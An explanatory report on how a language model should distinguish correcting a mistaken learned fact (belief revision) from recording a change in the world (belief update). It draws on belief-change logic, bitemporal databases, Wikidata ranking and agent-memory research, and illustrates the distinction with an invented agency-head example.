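# Belief revision and belief update when a document contradicts what a language model learned

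## What can it mean when a document contradicts what a model learned?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Most of its information about the world comes from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it is good at predicting a large collection of existing text. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing, so the model can take account of later events only if someone provides information about them. People often do this, usually by giving the model a document, and sometimes the document contradicts what the model learned. The model may have had the fact wrong from the start, or the fact may have changed since training. Logicians who study how beliefs should change treat these as different problems with different solutions. They call correcting a mistake belief revision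 and accounting for a change in the world belief update.

### Why models go on answering after their cutoff

Developers seldom keep training a released model on new text. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: retraining a large model is often impractical, and it risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning new material damages knowledge or abilities the model already had. Instead, developers normally use the newer text to train their next model.

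Meanwhile the older model stays in service. Claude Opus 3's training data end in August 2023, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, but developers could still send it requests until January 2026, according to the retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Newer models also stay in use long after their cutoffs. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for the company's most capable model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched the model on 8 September 2026 and will keep it until at least 8 September 2027, according to AWS's own page, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*. The model's knowledge was therefore already four months old when AWS launched it and will be at least sixteen months old when AWS withdraws it.

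A model's answer can contain outdated information without anyone noticing. Pęzik and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose cutoff they put at about October 2023, by asking about factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The model used older, less protective American thresholds to judge whether intervention was needed. It did not mention that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, or that its own information might be old. Such errors are easy to miss partly because a question about lead poisoning does not look like a question about recent news.

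A model's knowledge can also decline gradually before its declared cutoff. The same researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, which has a declared cutoff of January 2025 according to Anthropic, on 1,713 questions about events in the news. Its accuracy was already lower for events after February 2023, then collapsed for events after December 2024. A model may therefore know a great deal about one year and very little about the next.

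### Stored beliefs and supplied documents

A supplied document is text that a user, a developer or a search tool places in the model's context, which is the text the model can draw on while it writes its answer. Users often paste in an article or attach a file. In the usual sequence for search tools, described in *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), the system turns the user's question into search queries, retrieves pages, picks out and ranks the relevant passages, and has the model write an answer from them. The user may never have seen the document the answer is based on. Supplying a document does not change the model's parameters, so the model returns to its old answer in a new conversation without the document.

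Here, a stored belief means the answer a model gives consistently when it has no document. Triedman and Shmatikov asked leading models neutral questions about contentious American issues, first with no arguments in the context and then with arguments for one side or both. In 222 of 575 pairings of a model with an issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time without arguments. Even so, an authoritative source could easily sway most models on most issues. These were matters of opinion, with no correct answer to check against, but comparing answers with and without documents works just as well for facts.

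Researchers call a clash between learned information and a supplied document a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a study of what influences factual recall, distinguishes this from conflicts among documents and from conflicts within the model's own knowledge, which show up as different answers when a question is reworded. Under the definition above, which requires consistency, a model whose answer changes with the wording has no stored belief on the point for a document to contradict.

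Even a steady answer may not reflect everything the model has learned. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four models on questions about who holds a given position. In some cases a model preferred the former holder even though the researchers could also elicit the newer name, and putting a date before the question recovered the newer name in 61–81% of those cases. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test built on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative map, points to the same gap between what a model has learned and what it answers. Most models that know of the reform look out of date when asked a plain question but current when the question names the reform. An outdated stored belief therefore does not prove that the change came after the training cutoff. The training data may have included the change, and the model may still give the older answer, perhaps because so much more text repeats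 it.

### In what sense a model has beliefs

Whether language models have beliefs at all is an open question. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024), a critique of methods that rewrite individual facts in a model's parameters, describes several possibilities. A model might resemble an agent with one set of beliefs of its own. It might instead simulate many agents, expressing the beliefs of whichever author the context suggests, in which case it is unclear whose beliefs a new fact is supposed to change. Or it might resemble a database, in which case its builders are responsible for any inconsistency in its contents. Training that rewards truthful answers makes models more like a single agent, though Hase and colleagues do not think anyone knows how much more.

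The word "belief" can still be useful if it helps predict what a model will do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes this view, which philosophers call the intentional stance, but warns that a change of context easily changes a model's beliefs and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. So a model that gives a new answer after reading a document may have accepted the document's claim, or it may only be answering as if the document were true, as a reader might answer a question about the plot of a novel.

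Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the predictive idea by inferring a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpreting it as a degree of belief, and checking whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. The quantity was useful for highly capable models, and predictability generally rose with capability. This is decent support for talking about a model's beliefs when the aim is to predict its answers. It doesn't settle what, if anything, inside the model should be called a belief, and this report uses "stored belief" without taking a position on that question.

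### Rossi and Bianchi

The discussion below uses an invented example. During training, a model learned that a woman named Rossi heads a national agency, and it gives her name whenever anyone asks. A user then gives the model a document stating that Bianchi heads the agency.

The same document also gives Rossi's birthplace as Bologna, where the model had learned Turin. This second contradiction looks much like the first, one name against another, but it concerns a fact that cannot change. Agencies get new heads. Nobody gets a new birthplace. (A town can change its name, or even its country, but Rossi was still born in the same spot.)

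Four explanations are possible when a document and a stored belief disagree:

1. The stored belief was always wrong. Rossi never headed the agency. The training text may have contained an error, or the model may have attached the wrong name to the post.
2. The stored belief was right and the world has changed. Rossi headed the agency when people wrote the training text, and Bianchi has since replaced her.
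3. The document is false or fictional. Its author made a mistake, told a lie, or was writing satire or a short story.
4. The document and the stored belief concern different people or different times. There may be two officials called Rossi, with different posts and different birthplaces. Or the document may be an old page from the years before Rossi's appointment, when Bianchi held the job.

All four explanations are possible when the claims disagree about who heads the agency. A person's birthplace cannot change, so neither a change in the world nor the document's age can reconcile two claims about where Rossi was born. If both claims concern the same Rossi, either the model or the document has been wrong all along.

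An old document and a change in the world are easy to confuse, because in both cases the two claims were true at their own times. If the document is newer than the stored belief, the world has changed and the right answer about today becomes Bianchi. If the document is older, the right answer is still Rossi, provided nothing else has changed. More than one explanation can also apply. For example, Rossi may have left, but a careless reporter may have named the wrong successor.

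Sometimes a contradiction disappears once the reader sees what each claim is about. This is partly true of the blood-lead case, because an American threshold and a European one can differ without either being out of date. Which threshold applies depends on which workers the question was about.

A sentence that says only that Bianchi is head of the agency is very little help in choosing among the explanations. Hase and colleagues criticize the same lack of context in research on model editing, where a typical request to change a fact consists of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and a new ending, "London", with no source, supporting evidence or surrounding conversation. Real documents usually give a reader more clues to reason from, which may include a date, a publisher's name, or a phrase like "who succeeded Rossi in March".

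The main question from here on is how to tell a belief that was always wrong from one that has gone out of date. The possibility that the document is false still has to be considered, because the same evidence bears on all the explanations. If an unreliable document reports Bianchi's appointment, that is weak evidence for either explanation, that Rossi has left or that the model was mistaken about her. A model that trusts documents too much can accept a forgery as fact, while one that trusts them too little can dismiss real news as invented, which users have reported.

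The classical theory of belief change does not help much with this part of the problem. In the standard operation of revision, the reasoner always accepts the new information and then decides which older beliefs to give up, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). Later variants let the reasoner reject new information, for instance when it conflicts with beliefs the reasoner treats as beyond challenge. A model reading a page from the open web also needs to be able to reject what it reads.

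It also needs some sense of which facts can change, but the evidence on that is discouraging. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models accepted altered documents more readily about facts that never change than about facts that change regularly. If that pattern holds, a model would accept a false birthplace for Rossi more readily than true news of her successor.

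### Revision and update

Belief revision means changing beliefs because they were wrong about a world that has not changed, while belief update means changing them because the world has changed.

Everyday English and much writing about AI use "update" both for recording a change in the world and for correcting a mistake. The narrower sense, which covers only changes in the world, comes from the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon. They argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that the two operations need different rules. One of their examples of an update is a database command to raise an employee's salary by 5%. Correcting a typing error in the salary would be a revision. The new figure might be identical in either case, but last year's payslips are still right after a raise and may well be wrong after a correction.

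Katsuno and Mendelzon had databases and robots in mind, so applying their distinction to a language model with a document in its context extends their work. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), which uses the terms of belief revision to study how models handle retrieved documents, similarly cautions that the logical theory does not describe what happens inside a model. The distinction applies to what a good answer would be, however it is produced. If Bianchi has replaced Rossi, a good answer names Bianchi as the present head and still names Rossi for the earlier period. If Rossi never had the job, a good answer does not name her as head for either period.

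Research on language models has often failed to distinguish revision from update. Hase and colleagues list keeping up with a changing world and fixing individual mistakes among the uses of the same editing methods. They also note that as models improve, their remaining errors are on increasingly hard questions, so researchers struggle to find known errors on which to test a correction method. Researchers could instead use facts newer than the model's training data, which the model cannot have learned. Hase and colleagues find this idea promising but doubt whether such cases are representative of the older, misunderstood facts that a developer would also want to fix. In the logicians' terms, this approach would test revision on cases that call for update.

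## How does revising a belief differ from updating it?

Revising and updating can produce the same beliefs about the present. A model that is certain Rossi heads the agency will conclude that Bianchi now does, whether the document corrects a mistake or reports a succession. The results can differ when the agent's beliefs leave a question open. An agent that revises may use the new information to settle that question, because it treats the information as evidence of how things were all along, whereas an agent that updates treats it only as a report of how things are now.

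### Where the distinction came from

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief change now called AGM after their initials. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), Almeida and Casals's survey of the field's history, describes the theory's three operations. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. Contraction removes beliefs. Revision adds a belief and removes enough old ones to keep the whole set consistent.

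Logic alone does not determine which old beliefs should go. In an example from Almeida and Casals, someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú and that the two men are compatriots, and then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. The new fact contradicts the three beliefs taken together, so the person must give up at least one of them. AGM therefore sets out postulates, which are conditions that any reasonable method of revision should meet, rather than prescribing a single method.

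Database researchers had a more practical concern, which was that a database can be incomplete and the part of the world it describes can also change. Keller and Wilkins (1985), in *On the Use of an Extended Relational Model to Handle Changing Incomplete Information*, modeled the two separately. (Wilkins later published as Marianne Winslett.) Revesz (1993), in *On the Semantics of Theory Change*, credits them, along with Serge Abiteboul and Gösta Grahne (1985), with an early, informal version of the distinction.

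The distinction was not widely adopted at first. Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, offered one method for both revising a body of knowledge and updating a database. At the same conference, Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, showed how a method that works for corrections can go wrong when the world changes. She criticized a technique by the AI researchers Ginsberg and Smith, which adds a new fact while keeping as many sentences of the old description as possible.

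In her example, a woman named Agatha asks a robot to put a television on one of two ventilation ducts. The description of the room gains the sentence "the television is on duct 1 or duct 2". Agatha then asks the robot to put it on duct 1. The older sentence is still true, so the technique keeps it. Finally, she asks the robot to take the television off duct 1. The description now contains both "duct 1 or duct 2" and "not duct 1", which together imply that the television is on duct 2, even though the robot may well have put it on the floor.

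The same reasoning would have been correct if nobody had moved the television. Someone who had good reason to think it was on one of the ducts, and then found that it wasn't on duct 1, should look on duct 2. Winslett attributed the error to confusing the world with its description, since the smallest change to the sentences describing the room need not match the smallest change in the room.

Katsuno and Mendelzon turned such observations into a general theory in 1991, and drastically modified AGM's postulates to describe update.

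Revesz illustrates the difference with a jury. If a distant relative testifies that the defendant was a social drinker, and a close relative then testifies that he was an alcoholic, the jurors should revise their belief if they think the close relative knows better. If one witness testifies that the defendant bought a gun in January and another that he sold it in February, the jurors should update, and they need not doubt either witness. On this account, revision assumes that the new information is more reliable than the old, and update assumes that it is more recent. Revesz proposed a third operation, arbitration, for when neither assumption holds, as when a crowd of equally credible witnesses disagrees about who started a fight. A document that a user gives to a language model may also be neither more reliable nor more recent than what the model learned.

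### Possible worlds and the two constructions

In this branch of logic, a possible world is one way things could be, described by assigning "true" or "false" to every basic statement under discussion. Two basic statements allow four possible worlds, and ten allow 1,024. An agent's belief state is the set of worlds it has not ruled out, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of them. Winslett, in *Model-based semantics for updates* (online edition, 2010), compares this to a database user who keeps a set of databases, knowing that one of them matches reality but not which one.

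To revise its beliefs, the agent ranks all possible worlds by how close they are to the belief state as a whole. The worlds already in the belief state are tied as the closest. The agent then keeps the closest worlds in which the new statement is true.

To update, the agent ranks worlds by closeness separately for each world it considers possible, and each of these worlds comes first in its own ranking. The agent then replaces each one with the closest world or worlds in which the new statement is true. Together, these replacements form the new belief state.

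Let ψ be the old beliefs, μ the new statement, and [μ] the set of worlds in which μ is true. We write ∘ for revision and ◇ for update. The expression min(S, ≤) is the set of closest worlds in S according to the ranking ≤.

- Revision: [ψ ∘ μ] = min([μ], ≤ψ), with one ranking for the whole belief state.
- Update: [ψ ◇ μ] = the union of min([μ], ≤w) for every world w in [ψ], with one ranking per world.

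Consider two factories, A and B. The agent believes that exactly one of them is running but does not know which. It then learns that A is running. There are two worlds in the belief state, "only A runs" and "only B runs", and two worlds that fit the new statement, "only A runs" and "both run". A simple way to measure the distance between two worlds is to count the basic statements on which they differ:

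| World the agent considered possible | Distance to "only A runs" | Distance to "both run" |
|---|---|---|
| Only A runs | 0 | 1 |
| Only B runs | 2 | 1 |

For revision, the lowest number in a world's column is that world's distance from the belief state as a whole. "Only A runs" is at distance 0 and "both run" is at distance 1, so the agent keeps "only A runs" and concludes that B is idle.

For update, the agent instead finds the lowest number in each row. "Only A runs" stays the same. "Only B runs" becomes "both run", because that requires one change (A starts), while the alternative requires two (A starts and B stops). The new belief state contains "only A runs" and "both run", so the agent believes that A is running and has no view about B.

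The sentence "A is running" can support either answer, depending on the circumstances. If an inspector sees through the window that factory A is running, and nothing has changed in the meantime, B must be idle. Suppose instead that the owner has ordered the staff to make sure A is running. If A was already on, they had nothing to do. If B was on, they started A and had no reason to stop B, so B may still be running.

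Katsuno and Mendelzon's example has the same structure. Either a book or a magazine is on the floor, but not both, and someone orders a robot to put the book on the floor. Revision would lead to the conclusion that the magazine is not on the floor, even though the order gives no evidence about where the magazine is.

However, the update construction never uses news about the present to rule out a possible past. If the agent hears that the staff started A from a standstill, it can infer that A had been idle, so B must have been running, and both are running now. An agent that updates with only the statement "A is running" cannot draw this conclusion. *A knowledge based framework for belief change* (1994), which models both operations in a logic of time and knowledge, similarly concludes that Katsuno and Mendelzon's update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use.

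In the factory example, the new statement is compatible with what the agent believed, but revision and update can also differ when the new statement contradicts everything the agent believed. *Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a set of lecture slides by Nebel, Wölfl and Hué (2013), gives an example from Katsuno and Mendelzon. An agent believes that a five-bit register contains either 10000 or 00111, then learns that it contains either 00000 or 11111. Revision leaves only 00000, because changing 10000 to 00000 flips one bit and every other change flips more. Update finds the closest new value for each old value separately, so 10000 becomes 00000, and 00111 becomes 11111 because that flips two bits rather than three. After an update, the agent must therefore allow for both 00000 and 11111.

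Only revision compares the agent's original candidates with one another. In the register example, the agent that revises in effect drops 00111 because it would need more changes. An agent with only one candidate has nothing to compare, so revision and update give the same result if they measure distance in the same way. The Rossi and Bianchi example therefore cannot illustrate the difference as long as the model is certain about Rossi and the question is about the present.

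### The postulates

AGM's eight postulates apply to a set of sentences that contains everything those sentences imply. Katsuno and Mendelzon wrote the agent's beliefs as a single formula, which let them restate AGM's postulates as six, R1 to R6. Their postulates for update are U1 to U8. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ≡ means "is equivalent to", φ is any further statement, and a formula is satisfiable if it is true in at least one possible world.

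| What the postulate covers | Revision | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the new statement | R1: ψ ∘ μ implies μ | U1: ψ ◇ μ implies μ |
| A new statement that fits the old beliefs | R2: if ψ ∧ μ is satisfiable, then ψ ∘ μ ≡ ψ ∧ μ | U2: if ψ implies μ, then ψ ◇ μ ≡ ψ |
| Consistency | R3: if μ is satisfiable, so is ψ ∘ μ | U3: if ψ and μ are each satisfiable, so is ψ ◇ μ |
| Wording | R4: equivalent beliefs and equivalent new statements give equivalent results | U4: the same |
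| New statements joined by "and" | R5: (ψ ∘ μ) ∧ φ implies ψ ∘ (μ ∧ φ). R6: if (ψ ∘ μ) ∧ φ is satisfiable, the reverse implication also holds | U5: (ψ ◇ μ) ∧ φ implies ψ ◇ (μ ∧ φ) |
| Two new statements, each true after updating by the other | No separate postulate | U6: if ψ ◇ μ₁ implies μ₂ and ψ ◇ μ₂ implies μ₁, then ψ ◇ μ₁ ≡ ψ ◇ μ₂ |
| New statements joined by "or" | No separate postulate | U7: if ψ allows only one world, then (ψ ◇ μ₁) ∧ (ψ ◇ μ₂) implies ψ ◇ (μ₁ ∨ μ₂) |
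| Old beliefs that allow several worlds | No separate postulate | U8: (ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂) ◇ μ ≡ (ψ₁ ◇ μ) ∨ (ψ₂ ◇ μ) |

An operator is a rule that takes old beliefs and a new statement and returns new beliefs. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that an operator satisfies the revision postulates R1 to R6 exactly when it can be defined by ranking worlds by closeness to the whole belief state. It satisfies the update postulates U1 to U8 exactly when it can be defined by ranking worlds separately for each starting world. The revision ranking has to compare every pair of worlds, while the per-world rankings can leave some pairs unordered.

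The clearest difference is between R2 and U2. R2 requires an agent revising its beliefs to add any statement compatible with them and give nothing up. An agent that believes "exactly one factory is running" and learns "A is running" therefore concludes "B is idle". U2 requires an updating agent to change nothing only when it already believed the new statement. If the statement is compatible with its beliefs but new to it, the agent may have to give up some of them, such as the belief that only one factory is running.

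In an example from Nebel and colleagues, someone knows that the door or the window is open, then learns that the door is now closed. If they simply add the new statement to what they already know, they must conclude that the window is open. That conclusion could be wrong, because perhaps only the door was open and somebody has just shut it.

U8, the postulate behind the rows of the factory table, requires the agent to get the same result whether it updates its whole belief state at once or updates each possibility separately and then combines the answers. Areces and Becher (2012), in *Analytic AGM Revision*, point out that revision has no counterpart to U8. AGM's eight postulates constrain how an agent revises one belief state in response to different new statements, but they hardly relate the revision of one belief state to the revision of another. An agent could use one method for one set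 of beliefs and an unrelated method for a slightly different set, and still satisfy all eight. Areces and Becher also show how to build a revision operation out of update's separate rankings, which is one reason to ask whether revision and update are ultimately the same operation.

One consequence of U8, which Revesz reports as a general result of Katsuno and Mendelzon's, is that if one agent's beliefs imply another's, they still do after both update with the same statement. Revising by counting differences does not guarantee this. Suppose one agent knew that only B was running, while another knew just that exactly one factory was. Both learn that A is running. If they revise, the first concludes that both factories are running and the second concludes that B is idle. Their beliefs were compatible before and now contradict each other. If they update, the first again concludes that both are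 running, but the second leaves open whether B is, so their beliefs remain compatible.

Revesz proved that no operator can combine the two approaches by satisfying R1, R2, R3 and U8 together. The factory example shows why. Suppose an agent believes only B is running and then learns that A is running. Let X be its new set of possible worlds.

1. An agent that believed exactly one factory was running would, by R2, end up with just "only A runs". By U8, that result has to include everything in X. So B is idle in every world in X.
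2. An agent that believed B was running, and had no view about A, would by R2 end up with just "both run". By U8, that result also has to include everything in X. So B is running in every world in X.
3. X must therefore be empty, but R3 requires it to contain at least one world, because "A is running" is satisfiable.

Katsuno and Mendelzon propose that an agent correcting its beliefs should simply add any new statement that is compatible with them, while an agent learning that the world has changed should apply the change separately to each situation it considers possible. An agent cannot follow both rules at once.

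### Why update cannot repair a contradiction

A belief state is inconsistent if no possible world makes all of its beliefs true. For example, a company log might record that exactly one of the company's two factories is running and also that both are idle. If someone then reports that factory A is running, an agent that revises can recover, because R3 guarantees a consistent result whenever the new statement is itself consistent. In the construction, the agent still ranks all the worlds, so it can keep the closest ones in which A is running.

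An agent with inconsistent beliefs cannot make them consistent by updating. Updating changes each world in the agent's belief state, and an inconsistent belief state contains no worlds. Under U2, the agent must also keep its beliefs as they are, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including "A is running". U3 guarantees a consistent result only if the old beliefs and the new information are both consistent.

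Katsuno and Mendelzon thought this was correct. An update records a change in the world, and if the current description fits no possible world, the agent has nothing to apply the change to. The company has to find out which entry in the log was wrong before it can use news about the factories.

By extension, the same limitation would apply to a language model given two documents that make incompatible claims about the same moment. News of a later event could not reconcile them. The model or its user would have to decide that one document was mistaken, which requires revision.

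### Two working operators

The postulates leave the measure of closeness open, so they permit many operators. Dalal's operator is a standard example for revision. If the new statement is false in every world the agent considers possible, the agent adds all the worlds that differ from one of those in the truth of a single basic statement. It repeats this until the new statement is true in at least one world, then keeps only the worlds where the statement is true.

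Suppose the agent believes that two factories, A and B, are both running and learns that at least one is idle. One round of widening adds the possibilities "only A runs" and "only B runs", so the agent concludes that exactly one factory is idle. Dalal contrasted this with four earlier methods that kept only "at least one is idle" here. He considered his method better because it preserved more of the old beliefs. He also showed that it satisfied Gärdenfors's postulates for revision, and Revesz uses Katsuno and Mendelzon's construction to confirm that it is a revision operator. In hindsight, Dalal's suggestion of using it for database updates therefore looks like a mistake, at least where the update records a change in the world.

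Winslett's possible models approach is the corresponding example for update. It changes each possible world separately, as little as necessary to make the new statement true, and then combines the results. Revesz notes that it satisfies U2 and U8 when limited to simple true-or-false statements.

Dalal's measure counts the changed statements, whereas Winslett's rules out a change only if some part of it would have been enough. In the five-bit register example, an agent starting from 10000 could reach 00000 by changing the first bit or 11111 by changing the other four. Dalal's measure selects 00000 because it requires fewer changes. The two changes share no bits, so neither contains the other and Winslett's measure keeps both. The two operators can therefore give different results even when the agent starts with a single world, and in this case the cause is how they measure distance rather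 than the difference between revision and update.

Neither measure supplies knowledge of how the world works. In another of Agatha's scenarios, a television and a birdcage cover the two ducts and the room is stuffy. The robot moves the television to the floor. The expected outcome is that the air clears and nothing else moves, but the basic version of Winslett's approach produces six possible outcomes. In one of them, a newspaper flies onto the free duct and the room remains stuffy. The approach counts both the newspaper's movement and an end to the stuffiness as changes, and it doesn't rank one above the other. Winslett's remedy is to minimize changes of location before any others, which leaves only the expected outcome, but someone who knows enough about rooms has to supply that priority.

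### How good are the update postulates?

Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update have been criticized both for allowing too much and for allowing too little. Herzig makes the first criticism in *Logics for belief base updating* (1998). He shows that the postulates permit an operator that, whenever new information does not already follow from the database, deletes the whole database and keeps only the new information. Given the information that factory A was running, such a system would delete every unrelated fact, including the name of the town. Herzig regards Winslett's approach as the best example of a concrete update operator, partly because the postulates don't give programmers a usable procedure.

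The other criticism is that the postulates rule out too much. Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, compared ten update operators from the literature and found that most of them violate most of the postulates. They mostly fault the postulates rather than the operators, arguing that only one of the violated postulates is desirable.

Herzig and Rifi also argue that an update should not turn "or" into "one or the other but not both". Suppose factories A and B are both idle and the owner orders the staff to get A or B running. Under Winslett's approach, the possible results are "only A runs" and "only B runs", because starting both would change more than necessary, even though the order did not forbid it. Herzig and Rifi consider this a further reason to reject two of the postulates. They also examined how the operators handle general laws that the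 world must obey, such as the rule that only one object fits on a duct. Overall, they judged only two of the ten operators satisfactory.

Even the requirement to accept the new statement is open to dispute. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) lets an agent accept only the part of a reported change that could really have happened. These disagreements are about the details of what a good update operator should do, and they do not make revision a substitute for update. The factory and television examples show the difference without a complete list of postulates, because they rely only on the observation that a statement can become true without having been true before.

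## What else should change if the belief was wrong, and what if it was only out of date?

The right answer to "Who heads the agency now?" is Bianchi, whether the model was always wrong about Rossi or Rossi has since left. Other questions have different answers in the two cases. Suppose the model also learned that the agency has had three heads, with Rossi the latest, and that Rossi signed a licensing decision as head in March 2025. Suppose too that the document is accurate, and that if Bianchi replaced Rossi, it was after the training cutoff.

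| Question | If Rossi never headed the agency | If Bianchi has replaced Rossi |
|---|---|---|
| Who heads the agency now? | Bianchi | Bianchi |
| Who headed it at the training cutoff? | Bianchi | Rossi |
| Who signed the decision of March 2025? | Not Rossi, at least not as head; probably Bianchi | Rossi |
| How many heads has the agency had? | Three, with Bianchi in Rossi's place | Four, if Bianchi came straight after Rossi and had not served before |
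| How far should the model trust other beliefs from the same sources? | Less than before | As much as before about the past, though some may now be out of date |

A lawyer who wants to challenge the licensing decision needs to know who had the authority to sign it in March 2025. If there was a handover, a model that simply swaps one name for the other will name the wrong person. But if the model treats every contradiction as a handover, it will invent a term of office for Rossi even when Rossi never held the post.

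In the last row, an error and a change cast doubt on different beliefs. If a staff directory wrongly listed Rossi, the other names in it deserve less trust, including those of people who retired long ago. If Rossi simply left, the directory was right, and the doubtful beliefs are those about things that may have changed around the same time, such as her deputy's name, even if the model learned that name from a different and excellent source. How doubtful they are depends partly on how much time has probably passed since the cutoff.

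### Which other facts change with the reported one?

If Bianchi has taken over, other facts about the present have changed too. Rossi no longer draws the head's salary, and if the head always chairs the agency's board, Bianchi now chairs it. The agency's address is probably the same, and Rossi's birthplace certainly is. The document may not mention any of this. In research on reasoning about action, the ramification problem is working out what else changes, and the frame problem is working out what stays the same. Logic alone cannot solve either, because the answers depend on how agencies work, just as Winslett's robot needed to know something about rooms and ducts.

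Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use the footballer Lionel Messi as an example in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. When he moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league changed and his country of residence probably did too, but his nationality stayed the same. The paper calls the knock-on changes "ripple effects".

Correcting a mistake also has ripple effects, but these extend to beliefs about the past. If a model had wrongly learned that Messi once played for a club he never joined, correcting the mistake should also remove any goals the model had credited to him there. When a model learns that Messi has left Paris, however, it should keep the goals he scored there.

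What follows from a new fact sometimes depends on whether the old belief was wrong or only out of date. *ChainEdit* (2025), a method for spreading the consequences of an edit, gives the example of a girl called Alice whose mother is Rose. The edit makes a man named Carol her father. The method then applies the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse, which changes Alice's mother to Carol's wife, Mary. That would be reasonable if Carol and Mary had adopted Alice, but if the edit corrects a mistake about who fathered her, Rose may well still be her mother.

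A cautious approach leaves the doubtful cases to people. *The MMM Data Model* (2026), a specification for shared collections of knowledge, never deletes a contribution. To replace "the trousers are red" with "the trousers are blue", a contributor adds a new statement and links it to the old one. Some of the old statement's links to other material can safely carry over to the new one, but a person must review the others, much as programmers review conflicting changes to the same file. The specification leaves the method for deciding which links need review to future work.

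### How databases separate corrections from changes

A bitemporal database can record both kinds of change without losing anything, because it stores two periods for each fact. Valid time is the period when the fact was true in the world, and transaction time is the period when the database contained it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems and traces it to a classification that Snodgrass and Ahn published in 1985, the same year as the AGM theory. The 2011 version of SQL, the standard database language, added both kinds of period.

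Suppose a government database has listed Rossi since June 2024, and its staff learn about Bianchi on 10 March 2026. The rows below show what they would enter in each case.

| Situation | Head | In office from | In office until | Entered | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original entry | Rossi | 1 May 2024 | open | 1 June 2024 | 10 March 2026 |
| After a handover | Rossi | 1 May 2024 | 1 March 2026 | 10 March 2026 | open |
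| After a handover | Bianchi | 1 March 2026 | open | 10 March 2026 | open |
| After a correction | Bianchi | 1 May 2024 | open | 10 March 2026 | open |

The staff withdraw the original entry in both cases, but the database keeps it. Anyone who wonders why a colleague wrote to Rossi in January 2025 can see that the database listed her as head at the time. To find out who was head that month, they look at the entries that the staff have not withdrawn. Those entries list Rossi if there was a later handover, and Bianchi if the original entry was wrong.

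Wikidata, an open database that volunteers edit, uses a simpler method. Every statement is ranked preferred, normal or deprecated. According to Wikidata's help page on ranking, the deprecated rank is for statements known to contain errors and for "outdated knowledge", which confusingly means information that people once believed but that was never correct. Information that was correct in its time gets a start date and an end date instead. Wikidata's examples are a marriage that ended in divorce and a position that someone has left. The entry for the actor George C. Scott, for instance, can list his marriage to Colleen Dewhurst from 1960 to 1965. Under these rules, the statement that Rossi runs the agency gets an end date if she has left and the deprecated rank if she never ran it.

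Editors should mark an error rather than delete it, partly so that nobody adds it back in good faith. The rules don't settle every case. An invalidated election result is one accepted reason for deprecating a statement, but a politician may have sat in parliament for months before a court annulled the vote, and an editor has to decide whether she held the seat.

The ranks are also less clear-cut in practice than on the help pages. On Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers and users discuss software problems, one commenter pointed out that the normal rank covers both old but valid statements and alternative views that may be in the minority but do not count as wrong, and suggested a separate rank for outdated statements. In another discussion there, a user reported that many editors preferred to remove deprecated statements because readers could barely see the mark showing the rank. The number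 of statements with a preferred or deprecated rank had already risen from about 720,000 in June 2019 to about 15 million in June 2020.

### Memory for AI agents

Developers have begun to give AI agents similar records. An agent uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, and it often needs to remember facts between sessions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that stores a Friday deadline and then learns that it has moved. If the agent's memory has no validity dates, it may retrieve both deadlines and be unable to tell when each applied. The guide recommends four dates for each memory, two for when the fact held and two for when the agent's memory contained it. Because these dates take more storage and complicate searches, the guide says that most short-lived agents can simply favor recent memories.

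*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) presents one such system. When a fact changes, the system closes the old version and creates a new one, but never physically removes a version. Graphiti, another system, also ends a fact's period of validity instead of overwriting the fact, according to the survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026).

The bitemporal store typically treats a fact as true from the date when the agent observed it, such as the time of a conversation. *ElephantBroker* (2026), which also gives facts validity dates, ends an old fact's validity when the system takes in its replacement. If Bianchi took over on 1 March and the agent read about it on 10 June, the agent's memory would keep Rossi in office for more than three months too long. Some designs avoid this error. *Time and Space* (2026), in its overview of research on agent memory, describes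 a system that separately stores when someone mentioned an event, when the event occurred and how long the resulting fact held.

Dates also don't help if the system misclassifies the contradiction. *ElephantBroker* has one type of link for a fact that replaces another and a different type for facts that contradict each other. If it used the replacement link for a correction, its records would wrongly show Rossi as a former head. *EvoWiki* (2026), which builds a knowledge base from meeting records, handles facts that later meetings supplement, replace or overturn. It labels each fact with its current status and stores the passage the fact came from, so a person can at least check the source.

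### Editing a fact inside the model

A language model's parameters have no separate place to record when a fact was true, but researchers have developed methods for editing individual facts in them, so that the model gives a new answer even without a document. Supplying a document doesn't change the parameters, but tests of editing provide some of the most direct evidence of what else changes when a model takes on a new fact.

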